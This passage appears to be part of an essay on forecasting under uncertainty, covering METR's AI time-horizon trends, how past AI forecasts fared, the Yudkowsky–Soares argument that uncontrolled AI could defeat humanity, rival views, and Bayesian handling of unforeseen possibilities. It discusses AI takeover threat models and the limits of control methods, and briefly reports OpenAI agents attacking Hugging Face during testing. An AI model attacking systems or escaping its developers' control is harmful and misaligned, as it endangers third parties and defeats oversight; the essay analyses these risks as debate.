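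In *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith used "model-land" to describe where forecasters are when they treat a model as if it were the real world. In model-land, all the model's assumptions are true, so its best-fitting version gives the right answer. Thompson and Smith saw two ways out. Forecasters who repeatedly make the same kind of forecast, as weather services do, can compare their forecasts with what happened and learn how far to trust the model. For conditions that have never occurred, they can't make that comparison and have to rely on expert judgement about where the model is likely to fail. Thompson and Smith want modellers to state how likely they think it is that the model will mislead.

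The second way out depends on experts judging their own reliability, which they do poorly. An expert who trusts a model too much will probably also underestimate its chance of failing. Still, even a rough estimate of that chance is better than the zero a forecaster implies by leaving it out, and a planner can use it, as the port's managers could when they chose between a large terminal and building in stages. This answers the objection that a planner can't act on a warning that the model may be wrong somehow. Another objection is that rejecting a model leaves the planner relying on a vaguer one, but Thompson and Smith weren't asking anyone to give up models.

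### One series and three forecasts

The best-known trend in AI shows how much a forecast can depend on choices that the data do not settle. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, not how long it can work alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

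In January 2026 METR published new estimates from a larger set of tasks, with doubling times for three periods. If a quantity doubles every $D$ days, it grows over two years by a factor of

$$G = 2^{730/D}$$

The last column of the table applies each factor to the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the best system METR had measured at that point.

| Systems used | Doubling time | Growth over two years | Horizon after two years |
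|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13 times | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 48 times | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 302 times | 1,600 hours |

The first figure is a little under two working weeks and the last is most of a working year. All three rows come from one series and share their most recent points. METR did not retest the systems from before 2023, so the first row joins old measurements to new ones. Someone who thinks progress has followed one steady exponential should prefer the longest period, because it has the most data. But the early years describe a process that has ended if AI developers found a faster method around 2024, and anyone who believes they did should ignore those years. Calculating the doubling times more exactly can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether the underlying process changed.

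The uncertainty within each row is also large. METR's 95% interval for the middle doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which means two-year growth of between 113 and 23 times. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. On the older, smaller set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so replacing some tasks and adding others raised the estimated two-year growth from 21 times to 48.

METR then found a mistake in its own calculations. It models the chance that a system succeeds at a task of length $t$ as

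$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026 the fitting procedure included an unnecessary penalty on large values of $\beta$, which made all the curves too shallow. METR (2026) reported that removing it lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to raise the horizons of strong systems and lower those of weak ones, so it exaggerated the trend, and January's doubling times are probably a little too short. A 20% error amounts to between one and two months of progress, depending on which doubling time one believes. This was the easiest kind of failure to repair, and METR repaired it within weeks.

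The other choices have no single right answer. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Without the public tasks, it drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success can only raise the system's score, but it makes the curve steeper and lowers the horizon to 9 hours. Extending the three trends from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later, gives roughly 7, 8 and 9½ hours. The reasonable estimates for Opus 4.6 cover all three forecasts, so its release couldn't show which trend was right.

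Lucas's problem applies to the public tasks, because AI developers know about the test and could train their systems on it. Anthropic told METR that it had not done so, and METR suspects the gap mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. There were only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. January's set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. It thinks about one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even the slowest of the three trends leads to a horizon four times that long.

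METR's time-horizon scale is based on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. The statistician Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. A system can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was about 3.5 minutes, near the bottom of that 2-to-30-minute range. Part of the rapid growth since then may be a product of the scale, and forecasters who extrapolated it to tasks lasting weeks would expect too much.

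One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a January note for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are, and that horizons differ greatly between subjects. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight.

In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results on longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but AI systems did worse at work that calls for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The exponential trend has so far held for tasks where a computer can check the answer, and forecasters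 who apply it to all of AI research are assuming that it will also hold for the other tasks.

### How AI forecasts have fared

Many of the boldest AI forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Nobody can score those forecasts yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that a good record on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. Language models mostly drafted this review, and researchers at RAND checked it. It cites an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which the experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed.

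Surveys of AI researchers show how unsteady such forecasts are. AI Impacts, a research group, asked thousands of them when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer in 2023 was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same researchers gave a median of 2116, down from 2164, for when all occupations could be automated. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later dates to the time it takes to deploy machines, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Any machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the 69-year gap comes largely from wording. The wording alone could therefore put either date off by decades.

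Some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI's performance on several other tests. These errors aren't independent, because the questions all depended on the same burst of progress, but they were all underestimates. The Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, and most of the panel's questions are about 2027 and later.

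The best-known forecast from the other side is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, in which AI begins to automate AI research and soon far surpasses people. In the scenario, AI systems solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by the summer of 2025. A commenter in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum thread, noted that the best score that August was about 75%. The scenario also had the 80% time horizon, a stricter measure than the 50% one, reaching four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5, the best system METR had tested by August, reached 25 minutes. Another commenter took this as strong evidence against the scenario and doubted that any system could improve on GPT-5's result eightfold that year.

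He was right about the year, but models reached four hours soon afterward. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own scenario that winter and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a predicted year of progress takes about eighteen months. This is a fairly small error for a forecast that many readers had thought absurdly fast, though an error in the rate matters more the further ahead one extends it. Kokotajlo moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. The median forecast on the website Metaculus for a demanding version of AGI also moved about two years later during 2025, to around 2033.

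Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, overestimated AI progress in 2025 and underestimated it in 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding a reasonably compelling case that the 50% horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. After spending eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated in November that the company was improving its systems about twice as fast as before October 2025. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

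Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the factor of two could be anything from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with wide uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. But before METR's report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR added that its index covers easily checked tasks and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

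Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that increased spending and other inputs account for much of the acceleration. Forecasters would need to know whether they are right, because the acceleration so far also fits the explanation that AI is speeding up the research, which would lead to a different future. In that case, each improvement helps to bring on the next. If spending is the main cause, the acceleration ends when spending stops growing so quickly.

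Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's tests have been far too fast. Using figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own research, he estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives figures more than thirty times as long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports more impressive-sounding results. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

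If one treats OpenAI's two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fits METR's curve to them, the 50% horizon rises from about 55 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. This calculation is rough, because the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, but it suggests that Naam and the people he criticises are both describing something real, since a manager who can check the work and throw away half of it has seen much faster progress than one who needs it to be right four times out of five.

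### The argument that theory must come first

Most of these forecasters could afford to be wrong, since they found out and revised their dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people will not get this chance with the most powerful AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they conclude that everyone should stop developing such systems. Their argument has roughly five steps:

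1. If development continues, someone will build an AI system capable of defeating humanity.
2. Developers using present methods can't choose a system's goals reliably, and with most of the goals it might end up with, it would have reason to use that capability.
3. Defeat would be permanent, so nobody could learn from it and try again.
4. Success in controlling weaker systems is poor evidence, because those systems could not have won and so never put the methods to the test that matters.
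5. The methods therefore have to work the first time, and only a theory that explains why they work could give people good reason to expect that.

The third step is nearly true by definition. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, likewise say that humanity could not learn from any existential catastrophe and build better safeguards. On its own, the third step shows only that trial and error is no use against the final failure. People might still learn what they need from smaller failures beforehand, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth step.

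That step is a claim about structural error. Developers may have measured a relation among weak systems, such as that a certain kind of training makes them obedient. But the relation may depend on a condition that has never changed, which is that the systems had no chance of succeeding if they disobeyed. This condition resembles the chargers in the electric-car model. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem with space probes, which engineers can test on Earth but cannot reach to repair after launch. Several probes failed because conditions in space differed from the tests in ways nobody had allowed for.

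They don't claim to know when any of this will happen. They think some outcomes are easy to predict even if the path is not, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where its molecules will go. The principle is sound, but people are sure about the ice because they have tested the laws of heat many times. No one has a comparably tested law about the goals of AI systems, so applying the principle to AI needs more support than the comparison gives.

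The fifth step also has a difficulty. Any theory researchers develop before the transition is itself a model built under the old conditions, and they can test it only on weaker systems. If evidence from those systems counts for little, it does little to confirm the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a theory of causes is a better guide to untested cases than a record of successes. Tsiolkovsky's equation was reliable for rockets nobody had built, because it followed from mechanics that people had confirmed in thousands of other ways. But Newton's theory of gravity was at least as well confirmed, and it still failed to predict Mercury's orbit correctly.

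### Learning by building

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has worked on general intelligence since the 1990s, answered an earlier version of the argument in 2010. He thought that people would get a useful theory of safe AI only by building early general systems and studying them, and that a theory worked out beforehand would probably be about the wrong things, so he denies the fourth step. The history of engineering largely supports him. People built steam engines for more than a century before physicists had a theory of heat, which the engines helped to inspire. Boiler explosions killed many people during that time, but many engineers survived and could study what had gone wrong.

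OpenAI has defended a similar policy of releasing systems in steps. In a 2025 statement on safety, it wrote that it had once imagined AGI as a single moment but now saw a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to handle the next. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence for this view, because people survived a serious failure and the company changed its safeguards. But Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect this sort of warning before a failure that nobody survives, so the attack does little to settle the dispute.

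Splitting a large step into small ones reduces the danger only if people learn enough from each step to make the next one safer. If one large step carries a 10% risk of an irreversible disaster, and each of ten small steps carries 1%, the small steps carry a total risk of $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. If what people learn halves the risk each time, the total drops to about 2%. This requires time between the steps, and systems similar enough that lessons from one apply to the next.

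Researchers disagree about how much time there will be, and Sarma and colleagues describe three views. Some researchers expect AI to speed up AI research slightly, then moderately, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Others expect a feedback loop that packs years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a company before it has released anything. A third group thinks that shortages of hardware, data or ideas will keep progress slow even after AI can do the research. METR saw no major bottleneck to slow Anthropic over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and was not confident. A factor of two fits the first view and the early part of the second.

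### Slow diffusion and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the first step of the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a system would gain power over the world only as people put it in charge of things, however good it is at tasks. They expect this to take decades, as the adoption of electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work and satisfy regulators. They think nobody can predict the particular harms far ahead, so they recommend resilience, meaning defences that work against many kinds of attack or accident, whatever the cause.

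The evidence on diffusion is mixed. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months, according to Sarma and colleagues, but using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one. They also cite an early 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the present, but the mistaken belief is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them. For a similar reason, METR gave little weight to informal polls at Anthropic, where employees thought the latest system let them work up to twelve times as fast.

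Slow diffusion would protect people from dangers that arise through widespread use, but it would offer less protection against a system that does harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that resilience includes ordinary computer security, which would limit such a system. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system with no official power could take enough of it. Evidence from ordinary products has little bearing on that question, because businesses adopt those products voluntarily.

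### Preparing for several problems at once

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that the transition may be abrupt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. In the three years it takes to pass a law, technology would then change as much as it otherwise would in thirty. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many problems besides loss of control over AI, including new weapons, the seizure of power by small groups, and questions about how to treat digital minds. A theory of how to control AI would solve only the loss of control, and might make it easier for a few people to seize power by giving them obedient machines.

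They therefore disagree with the priority that Yudkowsky and Soares give to a single problem, more than with any of the five steps. They recommend postponing problems that future AI could help solve and starting now on work that will be harder later, such as agreeing on safeguards against the concentration of power before anyone knows who would benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that none of these preparations matters if the first powerful system kills everyone. That justifies focusing on one problem if extinction is nearly certain, as they believe, but if the chance is 10%, the world would still face the other problems in nine futures out of ten.

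### How good a model each side needs

Everyone in this dispute can work with an imperfect model. Engineers build safe bridges with approximate theories by making them several times stronger than their calculations require, and Tsiolkovsky's equation would rule out a single-stage rocket whether its tanks and engines weighed 7% or 8% of the total. A theory of AI control could also be inexact if it left a wide enough margin. Yudkowsky and Soares require a theory whose errors stay within that margin in conditions nobody has been able to test, and researchers have nothing close to that yet.

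Goertzel and OpenAI can use a more modest model that is good enough to show that the next system is safe to build and that the lessons from the last one still apply. The weak point is recognising the step at which this stops being true, because a good model and a bad one would have the same record of success until then. Narayanan and Kapoor have to judge how large a shock society can absorb. MacAskill and Moorhouse need a list that includes most of the important problems, but they can be quite wrong about when each will arise, since many of their preparations would still be useful if the transition came ten years late.

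## Reasoning about possibilities nobody has thought of

MacAskill and Moorhouse advise preparing for several problems at once. This requires a list of problems, and any list of future possibilities may leave out one that matters. Forecasters can set aside some probability for possibilities they can't name, and they need a way to revise their other probabilities when they discover one.

### Surprise inside and outside the list

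The number of airline passengers worldwide fell by about 60% in 2020. Imagine that in 2019 two planners had estimated the probabilities of different causes for a fall that steep. One gave recession 70%, fuel prices 20%, terrorism 9% and an epidemic 1%. The other listed only the first three. Covid surprised them both, but only the first planner had included an epidemic in the outcome space, and so had a probability to revise as the news came in.

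Statisticians measure the first kind of surprise as

$$s = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Something certain causes no surprise, an event given 50% causes 0.69, and one given 1% causes 4.6. Surprises from independent events add up, so two events given 10% each cause as much surprise together as a single event given 1%.

The logarithmic score is a forecaster's average surprise, and lower is better. It is the same formula that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed for comparing language models. Like the Brier score, it rewards people for stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has an 80% chance expects a logarithmic score of 0.50 if they forecast 80% and 0.64 if they forecast 95%. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most over rare events. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their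 Brier scores are 0.98 and nearly 1, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who gave it zero gets an infinite logarithmic score, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterward.

That is harsh on someone who just rounded down, as Tetlock told his experts to do. Metaculus avoids the problem by rejecting forecasts of 0% or 100%.

Never having thought of an event is different from giving it zero probability, even though the second planner's omission looks like a forecast of zero. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who really gives an event zero probability would happily bet everything they own against it. A person who has never thought of the event has no such confidence. If a colleague had mentioned epidemics, the second planner might well have said 2%.

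Forecasters can allow for causes they haven't thought of by assigning probabilities to broad outcomes. A planner who gave a 2% chance to passenger numbers falling by more than half, for any reason, would have allowed for the fall that a virus later caused without having thought of a virus. But that forecast would have been little help in deciding what to prepare.

### Probabilities of zero

A low probability can rise quickly if the evidence is good. At 1%, the odds on a hypothesis are 1 to 99. Three independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true, multiply those odds by 1,000, to 1,000 to 99, or about 91%. Six such pieces would raise a probability of one in a million to 50%. But no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

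The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended what he called Cromwell's rule. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives it as the rule that people should reserve probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and logical truths. Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

Forecasters can easily follow the rule for every possibility they list, but that doesn't help with the ones they leave out. If the listed probabilities add up to 100%, every other possibility implicitly gets zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn consider this a form of overconfidence built into ordinary Bayesian methods, since anyone using them assumes that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true.

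### The catch-all

The usual remedy is a catch-all, an extra entry for "something not on this list", which the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970. A forecaster asking what will power most new lorries in 2050 might at first give batteries 50%, hydrogen 30% and diesel 20%. To make room for a 10% catch-all, she multiplies these by 0.9 and gets 45%, 27% and 18%. If she later hears about lorries that draw power from overhead wires, she can move, say, 4 percentage points from the catch-all to a new entry for them and leave the others alone. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off".

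The catch-all is much harder to use when evidence arrives. Bayes' rule requires the likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis, and nobody can say how likely it would be under a hypothesis that nobody has specified. Let $\tau$ be the catch-all's probability beforehand, $x$ the likelihood of the evidence if the catch-all is true, and $L$ its average likelihood under the listed hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. The catch-all's new probability is

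$$\frac{\tau x}{\tau x + (1-\tau)L}$$

With $\tau = 10\%$ and $L = 2\%$, the answer is about 0.6% if $x$ is 0.1% and about 74% if $x$ is 50%. The forecaster has no basis for choosing between the two values of $x$.

Evidence that fits badly with every hypothesis on the list is still a reason to look for a missing hypothesis. But almost any detailed evidence is improbable. A fair coin has less than one chance in a million of producing any particular sequence of twenty heads and tails, and nobody doubts that the coin is fair just because it produced one. Wenmackers and Romeijn sensibly require that other results, much more likely under the listed hypotheses, were also possible before the evidence counts as a reason to look further.

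Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that a catch-all makes sense. They argue that to understand "everything else", a person would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which is what the person lacks. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls and thinks ordinary Bayesian methods can cope with new possibilities. Whether a catch-all makes sense seems to depend on the question being forecast. "Some other power source" is clear enough in a forecast about lorries, since anyone in 2050 could check whether it happened. It is much less clear what a forecaster means by giving 30% to "some other kind of change" in a forecast about the whole future of society.

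### Unconceived alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists' lists of possible theories have repeatedly left out the right one. Scientists accepted a theory after rejecting every rival they could think of. Their successors then replaced it with one that the first group had never considered, even though the earlier evidence also supported the new theory.

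One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the children. On this theory, a girl has her father's nose because some of the particles came from his nose. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered the possibility of a common cause, with both noses developing from the same inherited material. He concludes that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too, at least in fundamental theories about things nobody can observe directly.

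Critics reply that there are far more scientists now, with better instruments, so Victorian failures are a poor guide to modern ones. Stanford has answered that peer review and competition for grants favour safe projects, which may leave modern scientists exploring fewer radical ideas than their predecessors did. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is backed by measurements. Like the stories about Rutherford and Wilbur Wright, his cases also can't show how often scientists fail, because they leave out theories that have lasted, such as the theory that the heart pumps blood around the body.

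A forecaster can also make good predictions with a theory that scientists later replace. Astronomers who had never thought of relativity predicted eclipses very well using Newton's theory, because the two theories give nearly the same answer. An alternative nobody has thought of spoils a forecast only if it leads to a different prediction.

Stanford's argument is therefore a good reason to give the catch-all a probability above zero, but it doesn't determine how far above. The probability should probably be larger for inventions than for scientific theories. A new theory has to explain all the existing evidence, which rules out most ideas, while an invention only has to work and find users.

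### Keeping the old ratios

When somebody thinks of a new possibility, the forecaster has to make room for it by lowering the probability of existing ones. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed lowering all the old probabilities by the same proportion, so that the ratios between them don't change. They chose the name because ordinary Bayesian learning rules possibilities out, while their method applies when new ones are added.

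In their model, each state of the world specifies a result for every available action. A city that can buy battery buses or hydrogen buses, either of which may prove reliable or unreliable, faces $2^2 = 4$ states. The list can grow in two ways:

- **A new result.** Columbus could consider shipwreck, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a continent unknown to Europeans. If the city learns that buses can also catch fire, there are $3^2 = 9$ states, the old four and five new ones.
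- **A new action.** If the city hears of a third kind of bus, there are $2^3 = 8$ states, because each old state splits in two depending on whether the third kind is reliable.

Suppose the city gives the four original states probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If it then gives the five new states involving fire a total of 20%, the original probabilities shrink by a fifth, to 32%, 24%, 16% and 8%. The first state is still four times as likely as the last. If the city instead learns of a third kind of bus, each original state splits into two parts, whose probabilities add up to that state's original probability.

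Karni and Vierø derive this from assumptions about choice. The main one is that if two plans differ only in what they deliver in the old states, discovering new states shouldn't change which plan someone prefers. For example, a manager who prefers betting on the first state to betting on the second has no obvious reason to switch after learning that buses may catch fire, provided both bets pay the same if one does. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later developed a more general version, in which a discovery can also show that some of the old states were impossible.

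The method doesn't determine the 20%. Karni and Vierø say this is no worse than ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which doesn't supply the first set of probabilities either. That is true, but a forecaster usually chooses those probabilities before seeing the evidence, while someone who hears of a new possibility afterward already knows which answer would fit the evidence.

### When the ratios should change

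Keeping the ratios is a mistake if the new idea affects what someone should think about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are probably having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then someone points out that his birthday is coming up and that they may be planning a surprise party.

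Suppose he had given 90% to an affair and 10% to mere friendship, and he now gives 50% to the party. Scaling down the old explanations leaves an affair with 45% and friendship without a party with 5%, which keeps the ratio between them at 9:1. But people who plan a party together are also just friends, so friendship now has 55% in all. The ratio he cared about, affair to friendship of either kind, has fallen from 9:1 to 9:11.

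The ratios can change even if the new idea adds no outcome to the list. In another of their examples, someone wonders whether a cinema will show a thriller or a comedy, then realises that films also differ in how difficult their language is. She thinks the owner prefers simple films and that thrillers tend to be simpler, so a thriller now seems more likely. A forecaster comparing battery and hydrogen ships might similarly revise the odds after realising that ports have fire regulations.

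One might hope for a more careful rule about which ratios to keep. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, shows why that is difficult, using two cases with the same structure. In one, a guest in a flat hears singing in the shower and gives 50% each to the landlord and to Bob, the only tenant she knows of. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant. In the other case, she gives 50% each to heads and tails on a fair coin that she believes always has a lion on the tails side. Then she learns that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. If the new possibility gets 20% in the first case and 10% in the second, the sensible revisions are these:

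| Case | First option | Second option, as she knew it | New version of the second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord: 40% | Bob: 40% | Another tenant: 20% |
| Coin | Heads: 50% | Tails with a lion: 40% | Tails with Stonehenge: 10% |

In the shower case, the landlord and Bob stay equally likely, so the chance that the singer is a tenant rises to 60%. In the coin case, heads and tails stay equally likely, and only the lion loses probability. A rule based only on her earlier probabilities and on how the options fit together would have to treat both cases alike.

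The cases differ because of the guest's background knowledge. The guest knows that each additional resident is another possible singer, and that the picture on a coin doesn't affect how it lands. Mahtani thinks people often have such attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered, which would also explain why one guest is amazed to meet another tenant and a different guest is not. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers her by separating two steps. People first work out how the new possibility changes their view of the options, and only then assign probabilities. This seems right, although most of the difficulty is now in the first step.

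The same distinction applies to technology. A forecaster who learns that another private company is building a fusion plant should raise the chance that a private company will finish one before the government does, as with the discovery of another tenant. But the forecaster need not change the government's chances after learning that its plant could use either of two kinds of magnet.

Schipper worries more generally that someone whose list has just turned out to be incomplete may reasonably doubt the probabilities they based on it. In his model, a person holds several candidate sets of probabilities and uses whichever seems most credible. Suppose she gives 90% credibility to a set in which two outcomes are equally likely, and 10% to a set in which the first is twice as likely as the second. A new possibility then splits the favoured set into ten versions with 9% each, while the other set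 stays whole at 10%. She switches to that set, and the ratio between the two original outcomes changes from 1:1 to 2:1. The ratio changes only because she uses a single set. If she averaged them all, it would stay the same.

Keeping the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities is a reasonable default when the new possibility has no bearing on them, but the forecaster has to judge whether it does. Pettigrew thinks philosophers still have no satisfactory general account of how to revise beliefs when a new possibility comes to mind (*How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*).

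### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn also keep the old ratios, but they include a catch-all hypothesis from the start. Their main example is a food inspector testing a restaurant for salmonella. She believes each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and she thinks the two cases are equally likely. All five dishes she tests are positive.

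The chance of this is $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion, in a careful kitchen, and $0.2^5$, or about one in 3,000, in a careless one. Carelessness is now more than three million times as likely as care. An inspector who trusted her list would be practically certain of it. But five positives would be very unusual even in a careless kitchen, and this leads her to think of a third explanation, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. In that case the five positives were certain. If she decides that contamination would have deserved the same initial probability as the other two explanations, its odds against carelessness are

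$$\frac{1}{0.2^5} = 3{,}125 \text{ to } 1$$

An equal initial probability is generous for an idea she has only just had. But if she starts contamination at one in a thousand and divides the rest equally, its probability still ends up at about 86%.

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe two ways of handling the catch-all. In the "vocal" version, the inspector writes down its probability and likelihood as unknown quantities. She can't calculate the probability of any explanation, but she can calculate the ratio of the probabilities of any two explanations on her list, because the unknowns cancel out. In the "silent" version, she leaves the catch-all out and treats every probability as conditional on the truth being on the list. They recommend using the silent version most of the time and switching to the vocal version when a new hypothesis appears, because she then has to give the hypothesis an initial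 probability and work out how well it fits the old evidence.

They accept that this gives her only conditional beliefs. For some decisions that isn't enough. The port's managers should build their large ammonia terminal only if ammonia has more than a 62.5% chance. Suppose ammonia has a 70% chance if one of the listed outcomes occurs, and an unlisted outcome would be about as bad for the terminal as the listed alternatives. If the catch-all for unlisted outcomes is 5%, ammonia's overall chance is 66.5% and they should build, but if the catch-all is 20%, ammonia's chance is 56% and they should not.

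Inventing hypotheses after seeing the evidence is also risky. Someone who has watched twenty tosses of a fair coin can propose that the coin was bound to produce that exact sequence. This hypothesis fits the evidence about a million times better than the fair-coin hypothesis does. Even if its inventor gives it an initial probability of one in a thousand, it ends up about a thousand times as likely as the fair-coin hypothesis. When the next few tosses refute it, the inventor can propose another hypothesis that fits those tosses too.

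Ordinary Bayesians' predictions are guaranteed to approach those of the true hypothesis in the long run, provided that hypothesis is on their list with more than zero probability. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, because false hypotheses tailored to past data can keep being added forever. The proposed repair is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old evidence, so that only predicting new evidence can raise its probability. That would stop the coin theorist, but it would also stop the inspector from concluding anything about her strips until she had tested more dishes. The delay would be short for her, since she could open a new packet, but someone with a new theory about the next thirty years of technology might have to wait decades for the test.

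### Estimating how often something new turns up

Since the size of the catch-all can decide what to do, forecasters need a way to estimate it. If they have records of many similar cases, they can use a method that Alan Turing devised during the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The chance that the next case will be of a kind never seen before is roughly

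$$\frac{n_1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of cases so far and $n_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

In an invented example, engineers recorded the causes of 40 unplanned shutdowns at a group of power stations. Twelve causes occurred once each, and the other 28 shutdowns had causes that occurred more than once. The estimated chance that the next shutdown will have a new cause is $12/40 = 30\%$.

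This works because we can treat each recorded shutdown as if it were the next one and check whether its cause appears among the other 39. For twelve of the 40 it does not, so 30% would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. If the next shutdown arises in the same way as these did, it should have about the same chance of being new. With so few cases, the estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points in either direction.

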